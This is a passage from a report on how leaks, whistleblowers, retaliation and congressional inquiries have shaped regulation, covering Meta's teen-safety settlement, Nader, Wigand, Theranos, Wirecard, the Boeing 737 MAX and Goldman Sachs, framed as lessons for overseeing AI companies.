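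The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Civil liberties groups had argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability, and some Republican leaders in the House shared that concern. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the package left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as the main obstacle. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the original bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), leaving the two chambers with different bills to reconcile.

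Members of both parties accepted that platforms could harm children, and almost nobody in this dispute argued that there was too little evidence. The disagreement was about how far a law could go without restricting speech, and more documents about Instagram would not have settled it.

### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, could act without a new law because every state already prohibited companies from deceiving consumers. Internal research is an obvious source of evidence in such cases. Even before the leak, in May 2021, 44 attorneys general had asked Facebook to drop a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook continued the project until 27 September, less than two weeks after the Journal's story, and then paused it.

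That November a group of states opened a joint investigation of Instagram. Massachusetts helped lead it, according to the state attorney general's office in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, and sued Meta in 2023. Dozens of other states also sued that year, most of them together in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had designed its products to keep children using them compulsively and had lied about the dangers. Meta asked the judge to dismiss the claims, relying partly on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In October 2024 the judge dismissed some claims but let much of the deception case go ahead. That part of the case concerned Meta's own statements, an alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception", in the words of the ruling on FindLaw.

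As in Minnesota's tobacco case, the leak came first and discovery then supplied much of the proof. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over in the lawsuit. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled in its second week. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. Texas settled separately, which brought the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

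The settlement also requires Meta to limit teenagers' use at night, hide the number of likes by default and estimate users' ages. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the states will check compliance. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose an independent auditor, who gets access to the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The California Attorney General's Office adds that a court order will forbid Meta from making further misleading claims about its safety features.

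This is close to a verification duty, but it binds only one company. The tobacco settlements did nearly the opposite, opening the industry's files to the public but giving nobody the power to inspect a factory. Meta's auditor can inspect the company, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see the data.

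Meta now has a reason to want its rivals regulated, because it would otherwise lose users to them. On the day of the settlement, Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to join, on the reasonable grounds that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. About $5 billion of the payment is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments.

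New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. It had sued Meta separately in 2023, based partly on evidence from accounts its investigators had set up while posing as children. It won the first jury verdict against the company over child safety. EPIC reports that a judgment of nearly $1 billion followed in August 2026. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national settlement was weaker than what New Mexico had already obtained, which included a ban on sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors.

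A much larger New Mexico award has little to do with Haugen. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The case grew out of the 2018 exposure of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, which was closer to Haugen's allegations. Meta said it would appeal.

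### After Haugen

Other insiders have followed. Arturo Béjar, who had led child-safety work at Meta, testified to the Senate in 2023 and at the Oakland trial in 2026. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement "addresses but does not solve very significant problems". Kelly Stonelake, a former marketing director, has sued Meta over sexual harassment and retaliation, and writes about its child-safety failings in a newsletter (for example, *October 2026*).

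A later disclosure suggests that a leak can lead a company to limit the evidence it produces. Jason Sattizahn, who had studied the safety of Meta's virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on risks to children after Haugen's leak. Meta rejected the allegation. If it is true, the next employee to copy Meta's research will find less evidence of those risks.

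Haugen has been unsure how much she achieved. In June 2026 she told Pascual (2026), in *Frances Haugen*, that "we are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents". In October, with the settlement signed and a film about her opening in cinemas, she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, that "we have the ability to change a lot of things".

By then she was also giving advice about AI. Here & Now summarised her view in the headline *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). In *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'*, she told Nolan (2026) that she hoped staff at frontier AI labs would recognise themselves in the film and feel able to speak up. She opposes a pause in AI development because she thinks nobody could properly check that everyone had stopped. Instead, she wants the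 law to require outside auditors at every AI company, like those who examine a bank's books. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", but as a voluntary commitment. Haugen granted that AI companies publish far more research than Facebook ever did, but doubted whether it reflects what happens inside them.

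## Withstanding retaliation, and when it backfires

Frances Haugen had left Facebook and hired lawyers before she identified herself on television, so the company could no longer fire her. Most whistleblowers are more exposed to retaliation. Beri and Baker (2026) found in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that at least 77% of the insiders they studied first reported wrongdoing while still working for the organisation responsible.

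A company that wants to stop such a person can dismiss them, which ends both their salary and their access to evidence. It can also sue them, or threaten to, for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or hire detectives to follow them and pass anything embarrassing to reporters. If they have already talked to a newsroom, the company can pressure the publisher instead.

### How often it happens

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range, counting every unknown case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper one.

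By this count, organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. They harassed 27–37% and unfairly dismissed 20–30%, and four of the 30 received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, although 17–30% ended up better off. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, but at least a third also held a grudge and about a quarter had some financial motive. A company that looks for a discreditable motive will therefore often find one, even when the whistleblower is telling the truth.

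These rates cover only famous whistleblowers who got their message out, and Beri and Baker acknowledge both limits. For example, only 13% of their sample sought anonymity, which they attribute partly to their use of lists of famous whistleblowers, since anonymous sources seldom become well known. This selection could make the retaliation rate too high or too low. Dramatic retaliation helps make a case famous, but retaliation that silences a whistleblower keeps the case off the lists.

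### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer in his early thirties, was an unpaid adviser to a Senate subcommittee on traffic safety chaired by Abraham Ribicoff. He was also finishing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book that accused carmakers of neglecting safety and criticised the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car already the subject of more than 100 lawsuits. Shortly before the book came out that November, GM hired an attorney, who hired a private detective named Vincent Gillen. According to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, Gillen's agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives, pretending to check his background for an employer. They asked why he was unmarried and, because his parents were Lebanese, looked for signs of antisemitism.

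Nader did not work for GM and had signed no agreement with it, so the company could not fire him or sue him for breach of contract. It needed a scandal, but the detectives did not find one. The day after Nader testified to the subcommittee in February 1966, two men followed him into a Senate office building and asked a guard where he had gone. The police told them to leave. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about this, he told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed," according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the Federal Highway Administration.

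On 9 March GM admitted that it had ordered what it called a routine investigation to learn whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. Its president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee in a televised hearing on 22 March. He said he had not known about the investigation and denied that the detectives had used young women to entrap Nader. Ribicoff told Nader that they "haven't found a damn thing wrong with you". The book, which had sold steadily until then, became a bestseller.

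The push for regulation began before GM's blunder. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) dates the subcommittee's first hearing to March 1965, and President Johnson had sent Congress a proposal for vehicle standards a week before GM's admission. But senators already thought that proposal was too weak, and the scandal helped them strengthen what became the 1966 vehicle safety law.

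Nader sued, and discovery produced Gillen's secret recording of GM's attorney saying the company wanted something on Nader "to shut him up". GM settled for $425,000 in 1970, and Nader promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring the company. Much of what the detectives did was probably legal. *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (Fuld, 1970) held that wiretapping and unusually intrusive surveillance could invade a person's privacy, but that questioning his acquaintances did not. The senators were angry anyway, because GM had gone after their witness.

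### Brown & Williamson, Jeffrey Wigand and CBS

Brown & Williamson had far more hold over Jeffrey Wigand, its head of research, whom it fired in March 1993. Several months later it sued him for telling a colleague about his severance terms and threatened to withdraw his medical benefits. One of his daughters had spina bifida. Wigand signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement so broad that almost any remark about the company could break it. Brenner (1996) reports in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* that, while bound by the agreement, he told a Justice Department lawyer that, as far as he knew, the company had never committed fraud. The company later used that statement to call him a liar. But the lawsuit also gave him a reason to fight. He told Brenner that if the company had left him alone, "I probably would have gone away."

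Wigand began secretly advising the FDA, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview for *60 Minutes*, CBS's investigative television programme. On 12 September Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, warned the producers about "tortious interference", the legal term for persuading someone to break a contract. Brown & Williamson had not threatened to sue. The media lawyer James Goodale wrote that there was apparently no reported case of anyone bringing this claim by itself against a news organisation over something it had published.

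CBS had made itself vulnerable, though. Reason (1996) noted that the network had paid Wigand $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier story, agreed to cover him against libel claims and promised not to broadcast the interview without his permission. A jury could have taken these arrangements as encouragement to break the contract. CBS was also negotiating its own sale, and the family of its chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled the tobacco company Lorillard. Tisch denied any part in the decision not to air the interview. Don Hewitt, the programme's executive producer, described the legal risk as "a $15 billion gun pointed at your head" (quoted in Glantz, 2025, *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems*). On 12 November the programme ran a version of the story without the interview or Wigand's name.

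The confidentiality agreement kept the interview off the air before the company had even threatened CBS, but the agreement lost much of its force within weeks. The New York Daily News obtained a transcript and published it with Wigand's name, and Brown & Williamson then threatened the newspaper and CBS, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. In late November Wigand testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, although a Kentucky judge had ordered him not to discuss the company and his lawyer warned that he could go to jail. Newspapers could now quote his testimony without persuading him to break any contract, and the Wall Street Journal did so on 26 January 1996. CBS News' *60 Minutes' most famous whistleblower* (2016) says that the network showed part of the interview that evening and all of it on 4 February.

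Meanwhile the company was attacking Wigand's character. Its lawyers hired an investigations firm, which compiled a 500-page dossier on his alleged misconduct. The dossier included a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed, a letter he had written to return a damaged knife to a cutlery company, and an allegation of domestic violence, about which Wigand and his wife gave conflicting accounts. The lawyers also hired a public relations man, John Scanlon, to feed the allegations to reporters. The campaign had some success. A Louisville television station ran a report on Wigand's marriage, and Hewitt at first believed what Scanlon told him.

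Then the company's side sent the whole dossier to the Journal without checking it, according to Brenner. The Journal did check it, and reported on its front page that there was "scant evidence" for the accusations. CBS repeated that phrase when it described the campaign on air, according to the transcript on McSpotlight. Richard Scruggs, the Mississippi lawyer who had taken Merrell Williams's papers to Washington, was representing Wigand for free and had also hired an investigator with a staff of seven to examine the charges. The Justice Department began investigating Brown & Williamson and Scanlon for possible witness intimidation. Scanlon denied that it was a smear campaign and continued to call Wigand a liar.

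People believed Wigand in the end, but he suffered greatly for speaking out. Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* records that he went from earning $300,000 to earning $30,000 as a schoolteacher, and that his marriage broke down. He also received death threats, and someone left a bullet in the family's mailbox.

### Theranos and its former employees

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratories, knew many of the results were unreliable. Shultz complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and then to New York State under a false name. He later became a source for The Wall Street Journal. According to KQED, Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets, sent lawyers to make him identify other sources, and had private investigators follow him.

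Tyler Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board and sided with Elizabeth Holmes. In an interview carried by Michigan Public, Tyler described trying repeatedly to change his grandfather's mind. He recalled in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* that his parents told him to sign whatever the company wanted. Tyler refused, and later said in an interview quoted by SFist (2016), "Fraud is not a trade secret." His family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, which few laboratory workers in their twenties could have afforded.

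Cheung had less protection. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that in 2015 a man waited all day in a car outside her new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators. Boies's firm accused her of disclosing "trade secrets and other confidential information", according to My Central Oregon's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. She thought people were following her. A few months later she still complained to the federal agency that inspects laboratories, which later banned Holmes from running one for two years. Boies's firm also threatened to sue the widow of a Theranos scientist, in a letter quoted in Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower*.

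Holmes tried to stop the Journal too, by asking Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper and had invested $125 million in Theranos, to intervene. Like CBS, the Journal had an owner with money at stake, but this time the owner left the decision to the editors. The first story ran in October 2015.

The retaliation against Shultz became widely known only in November 2016, months after the laboratory regulator had announced its ban, so outrage about it cannot explain the ban. But it hurt Holmes at her trial in 2021, where evidence of her efforts to stop the Journal's investigation supported the case that she was running a deliberate fraud (Fortune, 2023). Someone who honestly believes in a product may well sue a critic, but private detectives and threats to several former employees suggest that she knew what they would say. The jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

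### Wirecard and the German regulator

Critics of Wirecard, a German payments company, had to contend with the state as well as the company. In February 2016 Fraser Perring, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), helped write a report accusing Wirecard of wrongdoing and sent his findings to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely campaign* reports Perring's account that he heard nothing until 2018, when he learned that he was under criminal investigation.

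In January and February 2019, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma reported in the Financial Times that Wirecard staff appeared to have forged and backdated contracts. The shares plunged, and Wirecard said it was the victim of market manipulation. BaFin banned short selling of the shares for two months. In April (the date is from PYMNTS), it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including both reporters. The reporters also faced attempted bribery and threats from expensive London lawyers, according to CPJ, a press-freedom group. McCrum recalled that the company had its lawsuit delivered to his home, as if to say, "we know where you live" (quoted in Whistleblower Network News).

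None of this stopped the Financial Times, but it probably delayed Wirecard's collapse. Investors could take the ban and the complaint as signs that the German authorities suspected the critics more than the company. Wirecard survived until June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Munich prosecutors closed the case against the reporters that September, saying their work had been "fundamentally accurate", the Daily Herald reported. The Financial Times said BaFin should never have made the complaint, according to Reuters' *German prosecutors drop probe into FT over Wirecard* (2020).

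Germany then changed its supervision of company accounts. Previously, a private panel made the first check, relying on companies to cooperate, and BaFin normally stepped in only if that failed. Parliament held an inquiry, BaFin's president lost his job, and in May 2021 parliament passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, which made BaFin responsible for the whole process. BaFin can now demand information from third parties and, with a court's approval, search premises. The law also requires listed companies to change their audit firm after at most ten years, makes auditors liable for larger sums and restricts share trading by BaFin's staff. The missing money was the main reason for these changes, and Germany would probably have passed a similar law even if BaFin had merely ignored the Financial Times. But the complaint made it hard for BaFin to argue that nobody had warned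 it.

### When retaliation backfires

Retaliation seems likely to backfire when people discover it, can trace it to the company and can bring it to a body with the power to respond. GM's investigation of Nader met all three conditions. The Senate's police caught the detectives, GM admitted hiring them, and the senators who heard its apology were already working on a car safety law.

Retaliation can be public and still work, as the Wirecard case shows. BaFin's actions were public from the start, but for more than a year they damaged the reporters more than the company, because a criminal complaint from a regulator looked like ordinary law enforcement. They became an embarrassment only when the reporting turned out to be true. Brown & Williamson's allegations likewise harmed Wigand until the Journal investigated them. Retaliation seems to backfire only after someone credible has investigated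 the accusations against a source and found them weak. A source who was hiding a real crime might be discredited by that investigation even if their evidence against the company were sound.

Wigand's case also supports the idea that retaliation backfires only when it can be traced to a culprit. The death threats were the worst thing that happened to him, but no one could show who had sent them, and they did Brown & Williamson little harm. The dossier was much milder, but it came from the company's side.

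The body that responds must also be independent of whoever is retaliating. BaFin could hardly protect reporters from its own complaint, so the remedy had to wait for parliament. The responding body's powers also matter. The Justice Department could investigate the treatment of Wigand as a crime, but it could not write rules for cigarettes, and Congress did not do so for another thirteen years. Outrage over retaliation can make a source more credible, and it can make a bill more urgent if someone has drafted one.

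Contracts and lawyers' letters are less likely to backfire than detectives, because they look like normal business. Wigand's confidentiality clause kept a major network from broadcasting his interview, but no senator would have held a televised hearing about such a clause. Staff at a frontier AI developer are more likely to face this kind of pressure than to be investigated by private detectives. Beri and Baker add that the AI industry is small, close-knit and very well paid, so an employee who speaks up could lose friends and a career without the company doing anything that would shock the public.

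### Silence leaves no record

All four stories are well known because the retaliation failed, so they are a poor guide to how often retaliation works. Suppose 100 companies each threaten a source, 90 of the sources give in, and the threats backfire on five of the other ten companies. A historian who can find only those ten cases will conclude that retaliation backfires half the time, when the true rate is one in twenty.

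These numbers are invented, but the cases suggest that the problem is real. Wigand said he would probably have gone away, and Shultz's own parents urged him to sign. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that GM had used the same detective firm to watch about 25 other critics. If he was right, those investigations led to no hearing or apology. Beri and Baker found that at least 43% of the whistleblowers they studied had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. Their sample includes only people who spoke up anyway, so it leaves out anyone whom that fear or doubt kept silent.

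A company's lawyers may therefore be right to expect a threatening letter to work. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a list of sources made before anyone knew how their cases would end, such as a list of every employee who had raised a safety concern internally. Companies hold those lists, and settlements usually forbid both sides from discussing the dispute.

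## Turning a press story into a legislative investigation, as with the Boeing 737 MAX

A company can refuse to show a reporter its records, but refusing a congressional committee is much harder. In March 2019, a House committee began investigating the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the airliners crashed within five months. The inquiry drew on newspaper reporting, employees' accounts and Boeing's files, and led to a new law in December 2020.

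### The fault and who approved it

The MAX was an update of a plane first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. Wind-tunnel tests in 2012 showed that the nose tended to rise during one extreme manoeuvre. Engineers corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilot.

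In the original design, MCAS acted only when both the plane's vertical acceleration and its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the acceleration condition. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilot corrected it. Two uncorrected pushes would take the tail to its limit.

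On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. Before the first crash, pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the regulator's permission.

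That regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must certify a new design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Until 2004 the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. Under the system that followed, Boeing appointed them and they reported to its managers. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for Congress's research service, notes that the FAA handed Boeing the certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, in September 2016. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful six months earlier.

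Delegation had a practical purpose. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Engineers who leave Boeing for the government also lose touch with the newest technology within a few years.

### The Seattle Times story

Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times sent Boeing and the FAA detailed questions about MCAS four days before the second crash. His story ran on 17 March 2019, a week after the crash, and is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*. Current and former engineers had described Boeing's safety analysis to him on condition of anonymity. The analysis still listed 0.6 degrees as the furthest MCAS could move the horizontal tail, and FAA engineers learned of the actual 2.5-degree limit only from a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines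 after the Lion Air crash. The analysis also ignored the possibility that MCAS could move the tail repeatedly. It rated the worst MCAS failure as "hazardous", a category that normally requires more than one sensor.

In May the newspaper reported that Boeing had removed a senior engineer, one of the employees who acted for the FAA, from the MAX programme after he insisted on stricter tests of the engines' fire-suppression system. In June it reported Boeing's calculation that a hazardous MCAS failure would happen about once in 223 trillion flight hours. The whole MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year.

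Boeing responded that the March story contained "some significant mischaracterizations" but did not identify any, and the newspaper could not make it do so.

### How a committee takes over

A committee needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over the subject under its chamber's rules, before it can investigate. The House Transportation Committee oversees the FAA, so it could begin investigating within days of the second crash. Several committees have a claim to jurisdiction over AI, and the lawmakers who plan to investigate AI companies in 2027 will have to sort out those claims.

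Staff then write to the company and the regulator, listing the records they want and setting a deadline. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee sent 12 such letters and received about 600,000 pages. The report's tally of the committee's work mentions no subpoenas. Companies often answer a letter because they know a subpoena can follow.

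Staff use the records to decide whom to interview and what to ask. The committee held two dozen formal interviews, including with the MAX's former general manager and its chief engineer. An investigator can put a witness's own emails in front of them, and lying to congressional investigators is a crime even when the witness isn't under oath. Reporters have neither advantage, but they can publish much sooner and promise a nervous source anonymity.

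Public hearings work best once staff know most of the answers. In October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had to answer questions on the record, as the tobacco executives had in 1994, and victims' relatives sat behind him. Boeing dismissed him that December. The committee can't fine or prosecute anyone itself. Finally, the staff write a report, which gives members a common set of facts to use in drafting a bill.

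### What the records added

The messages that got the most attention were not always the best evidence. In October 2019 Congress released a 2016 exchange in which Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing had given the exchange to the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash, but the FAA did not see it until October. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of other messages, including one that described the plane as "designed by clowns". Many of those messages concerned flight simulator problems rather than MCAS.

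Some of the duller documents were more damaging. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff decided to present it as an addition to an existing system, and an engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in three seconds. The committee found that four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

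The FAA's files were embarrassing too. After the Lion Air crash, the agency estimated that the existing design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix because it believed new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019. The public learned of the crash estimate at a committee hearing in December 2019.

Insiders also approached the committee directly. One gave it a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, testified that in 2018 he had urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson said he told the executive that the military would stop in such conditions, and the executive replied, "The military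 is not a profit-making organization."

The committee published its final report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and for concealing information, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing and the FAA had both maintained that the certification followed the rules. The committee accepted this, but concluded from the two crashes that the rules themselves were inadequate.

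### What the law changed, and what it left to Boeing

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But their leaders co-sponsored the committee's bill, which the House passed on 17 November 2020. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes how negotiators then put the final text into the must-pass year-end funding bill, which also contained pandemic relief. The president signed it on 27 December.

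Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) made these main changes:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and must report later design changes. Knowingly withholding this information can cost up to $1 million per violation.
- Flight manuals must describe such systems.
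- The FAA may not delegate approval of a safety-critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, unless the task is routine.
- The FAA must approve each new employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on its behalf, and can remove them.
- Managers may not harass or threaten these employees, or give them other work that interferes with their duties for the FAA.
- A panel of outside experts can enter manufacturers' premises, read unredacted records and interview staff before reporting on each company's safety culture.

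The Act also extended anti-retaliation protection to manufacturers' employees and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification by delegating more of the work. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the Act cancelled an older plan for further self-certification that the FAA had never put into effect.

The disclosure requirement is a verification duty aimed closely at what went wrong with MCAS. But Boeing still nominates and pays the engineers who check its planes, and it does most of the checking. Several engineers had told The Seattle Times that the FAA should go back to choosing these people and supervising them directly. Congress gave the FAA a veto over appointments and assigned FAA advisers to the engineers, but left the engineers inside Boeing's chain of command. Boeing also investigates complaints of interference itself, though it must report them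 to the FAA. Elias notes that the FAA is required to audit each company's certification unit only once every seven years.

### The door plug and after

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines, minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel, known as a door plug, to allow a repair. Nobody had recorded the work or reinstalled the four bolts that held the panel in place.

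This was a manufacturing failure, but most of the 2020 law concerned design. The law added a penalty of up to $1 million for presenting a plane that did not match its approved design, but the penalty can be imposed only if somebody notices the mismatch. Pierson had warned about the same factory in 2018. The committee published his warnings, but it put far more of its findings about MCAS into law than its findings about the factory.

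The expert panel reported seven weeks after the accident. The law had required the FAA to convene it within 30 days, but the agency took two years. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, which made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed an FAA representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards. Congress had outlawed such pressure five years earlier. The case suggests that the pressure continued and that the FAA was now willing to punish it, though the fines are small for a company with annual sales of more than $60 billion.

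More hearings followed the accident. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had taken shortcuts in joining sections of its 787 airliner, which Boeing denied. Muilenburg's successor, Dave Calhoun, testified in June. Neither hearing led to a law like the one passed in 2020. The toughest response came from the FAA, which used its existing powers to limit Boeing to 38 new MAX planes a month.

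The FAA has since relaxed its controls. It had taken over the final check of each new MAX in 2019 and of each 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the agency did these checks in alternate weeks from September 2025, and that the FAA gave them all back to Boeing in July 2026 because both had been reaching similar findings. The production limit had risen to 47 a month by then. Comparing results is a sensible way to decide when to trust a company again, although Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was doing so. The transport department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, is examining how the FAA supervises Boeing and its suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

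Final checks show only whether a plane matches its approved design, and Congress soon relaxed one of its rules for approving new designs. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but the largest version of the MAX lacked one and was behind schedule. Congress waived the deadline in another year-end funding bill, in exchange for other safety improvements. The FAA approved that plane in October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

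The criminal case over MCAS ended without a conviction. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, but a judge rejected it. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at the department's request.

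### Would the deaths have been enough?

Congress would almost certainly have investigated the MAX even without The Seattle Times story. Regulators around the world had grounded the plane by 13 March 2019, four days before it appeared, and a grand jury had already issued a subpoena. Data from the Lion Air flight recorder had pointed to MCAS months earlier.

But deaths do not determine what an inquiry examines. The first crash killed 189 people but did not lead to a congressional investigation. Boeing maintained that the pilots should have followed a standard checklist, and many commentators blamed foreign airlines' training and maintenance. Less than a month before that crash, Congress had told the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Even after the second crash, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary called delegation appropriate and effective, and recommended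 keeping it with some changes. An inquiry that began from Boeing's account could have ended with a software fix and more pilot training.

The newspaper made delegation a central question within a week of the second crash, before any official body had issued a report. Its May story about the engineer whom Boeing removed described the kind of interference that the law later banned. The committee might have reached the same subjects anyway, since unions representing FAA staff had complained about delegation in 2017 and insiders were contacting the committee directly. The reporting therefore probably did more to steer the inquiry than to start it. Boeing's records had a clearer effect on the law. For instance, the disclosure duty covers almost exactly what the records showed Boeing had kept from the FAA.

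### The Goldman Sachs hearing

Few lawmakers openly opposed tighter rules for aircraft after 346 deaths, so the Boeing case is weak evidence of whether a hearing can overcome organised opposition. A Senate hearing on 27 April 2010 is a better test. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs about mortgage securities it had sold before the 2008 financial crisis. His staff had spent more than a year collecting documents. Levin repeatedly read out a crude email in which a Goldman executive disparaged an investment that the bank went on selling to clients. Goldman denied misleading its clients.

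That week Senate Republicans were blocking debate on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad overhaul of financial regulation. They gave way the day after the hearing. The timing suggests that Levin had made it politically harder to be seen protecting banks, but Republicans also had other reasons to give way. The SEC had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing, and Republican leaders said they had won assurances about future bailouts. Most Republicans still opposed the bill. Only four Republican senators voted for it in May, and three for the final version in July.

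The hearing did affect one part of the law. Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley secured a ban on certain conflicts of interest, such as a firm's betting against securities it had just packaged and sold. The hearing could influence the vote because the bill was already on the Senate floor. The SEC did not adopt the rule that put the ban into effect until November 2023.

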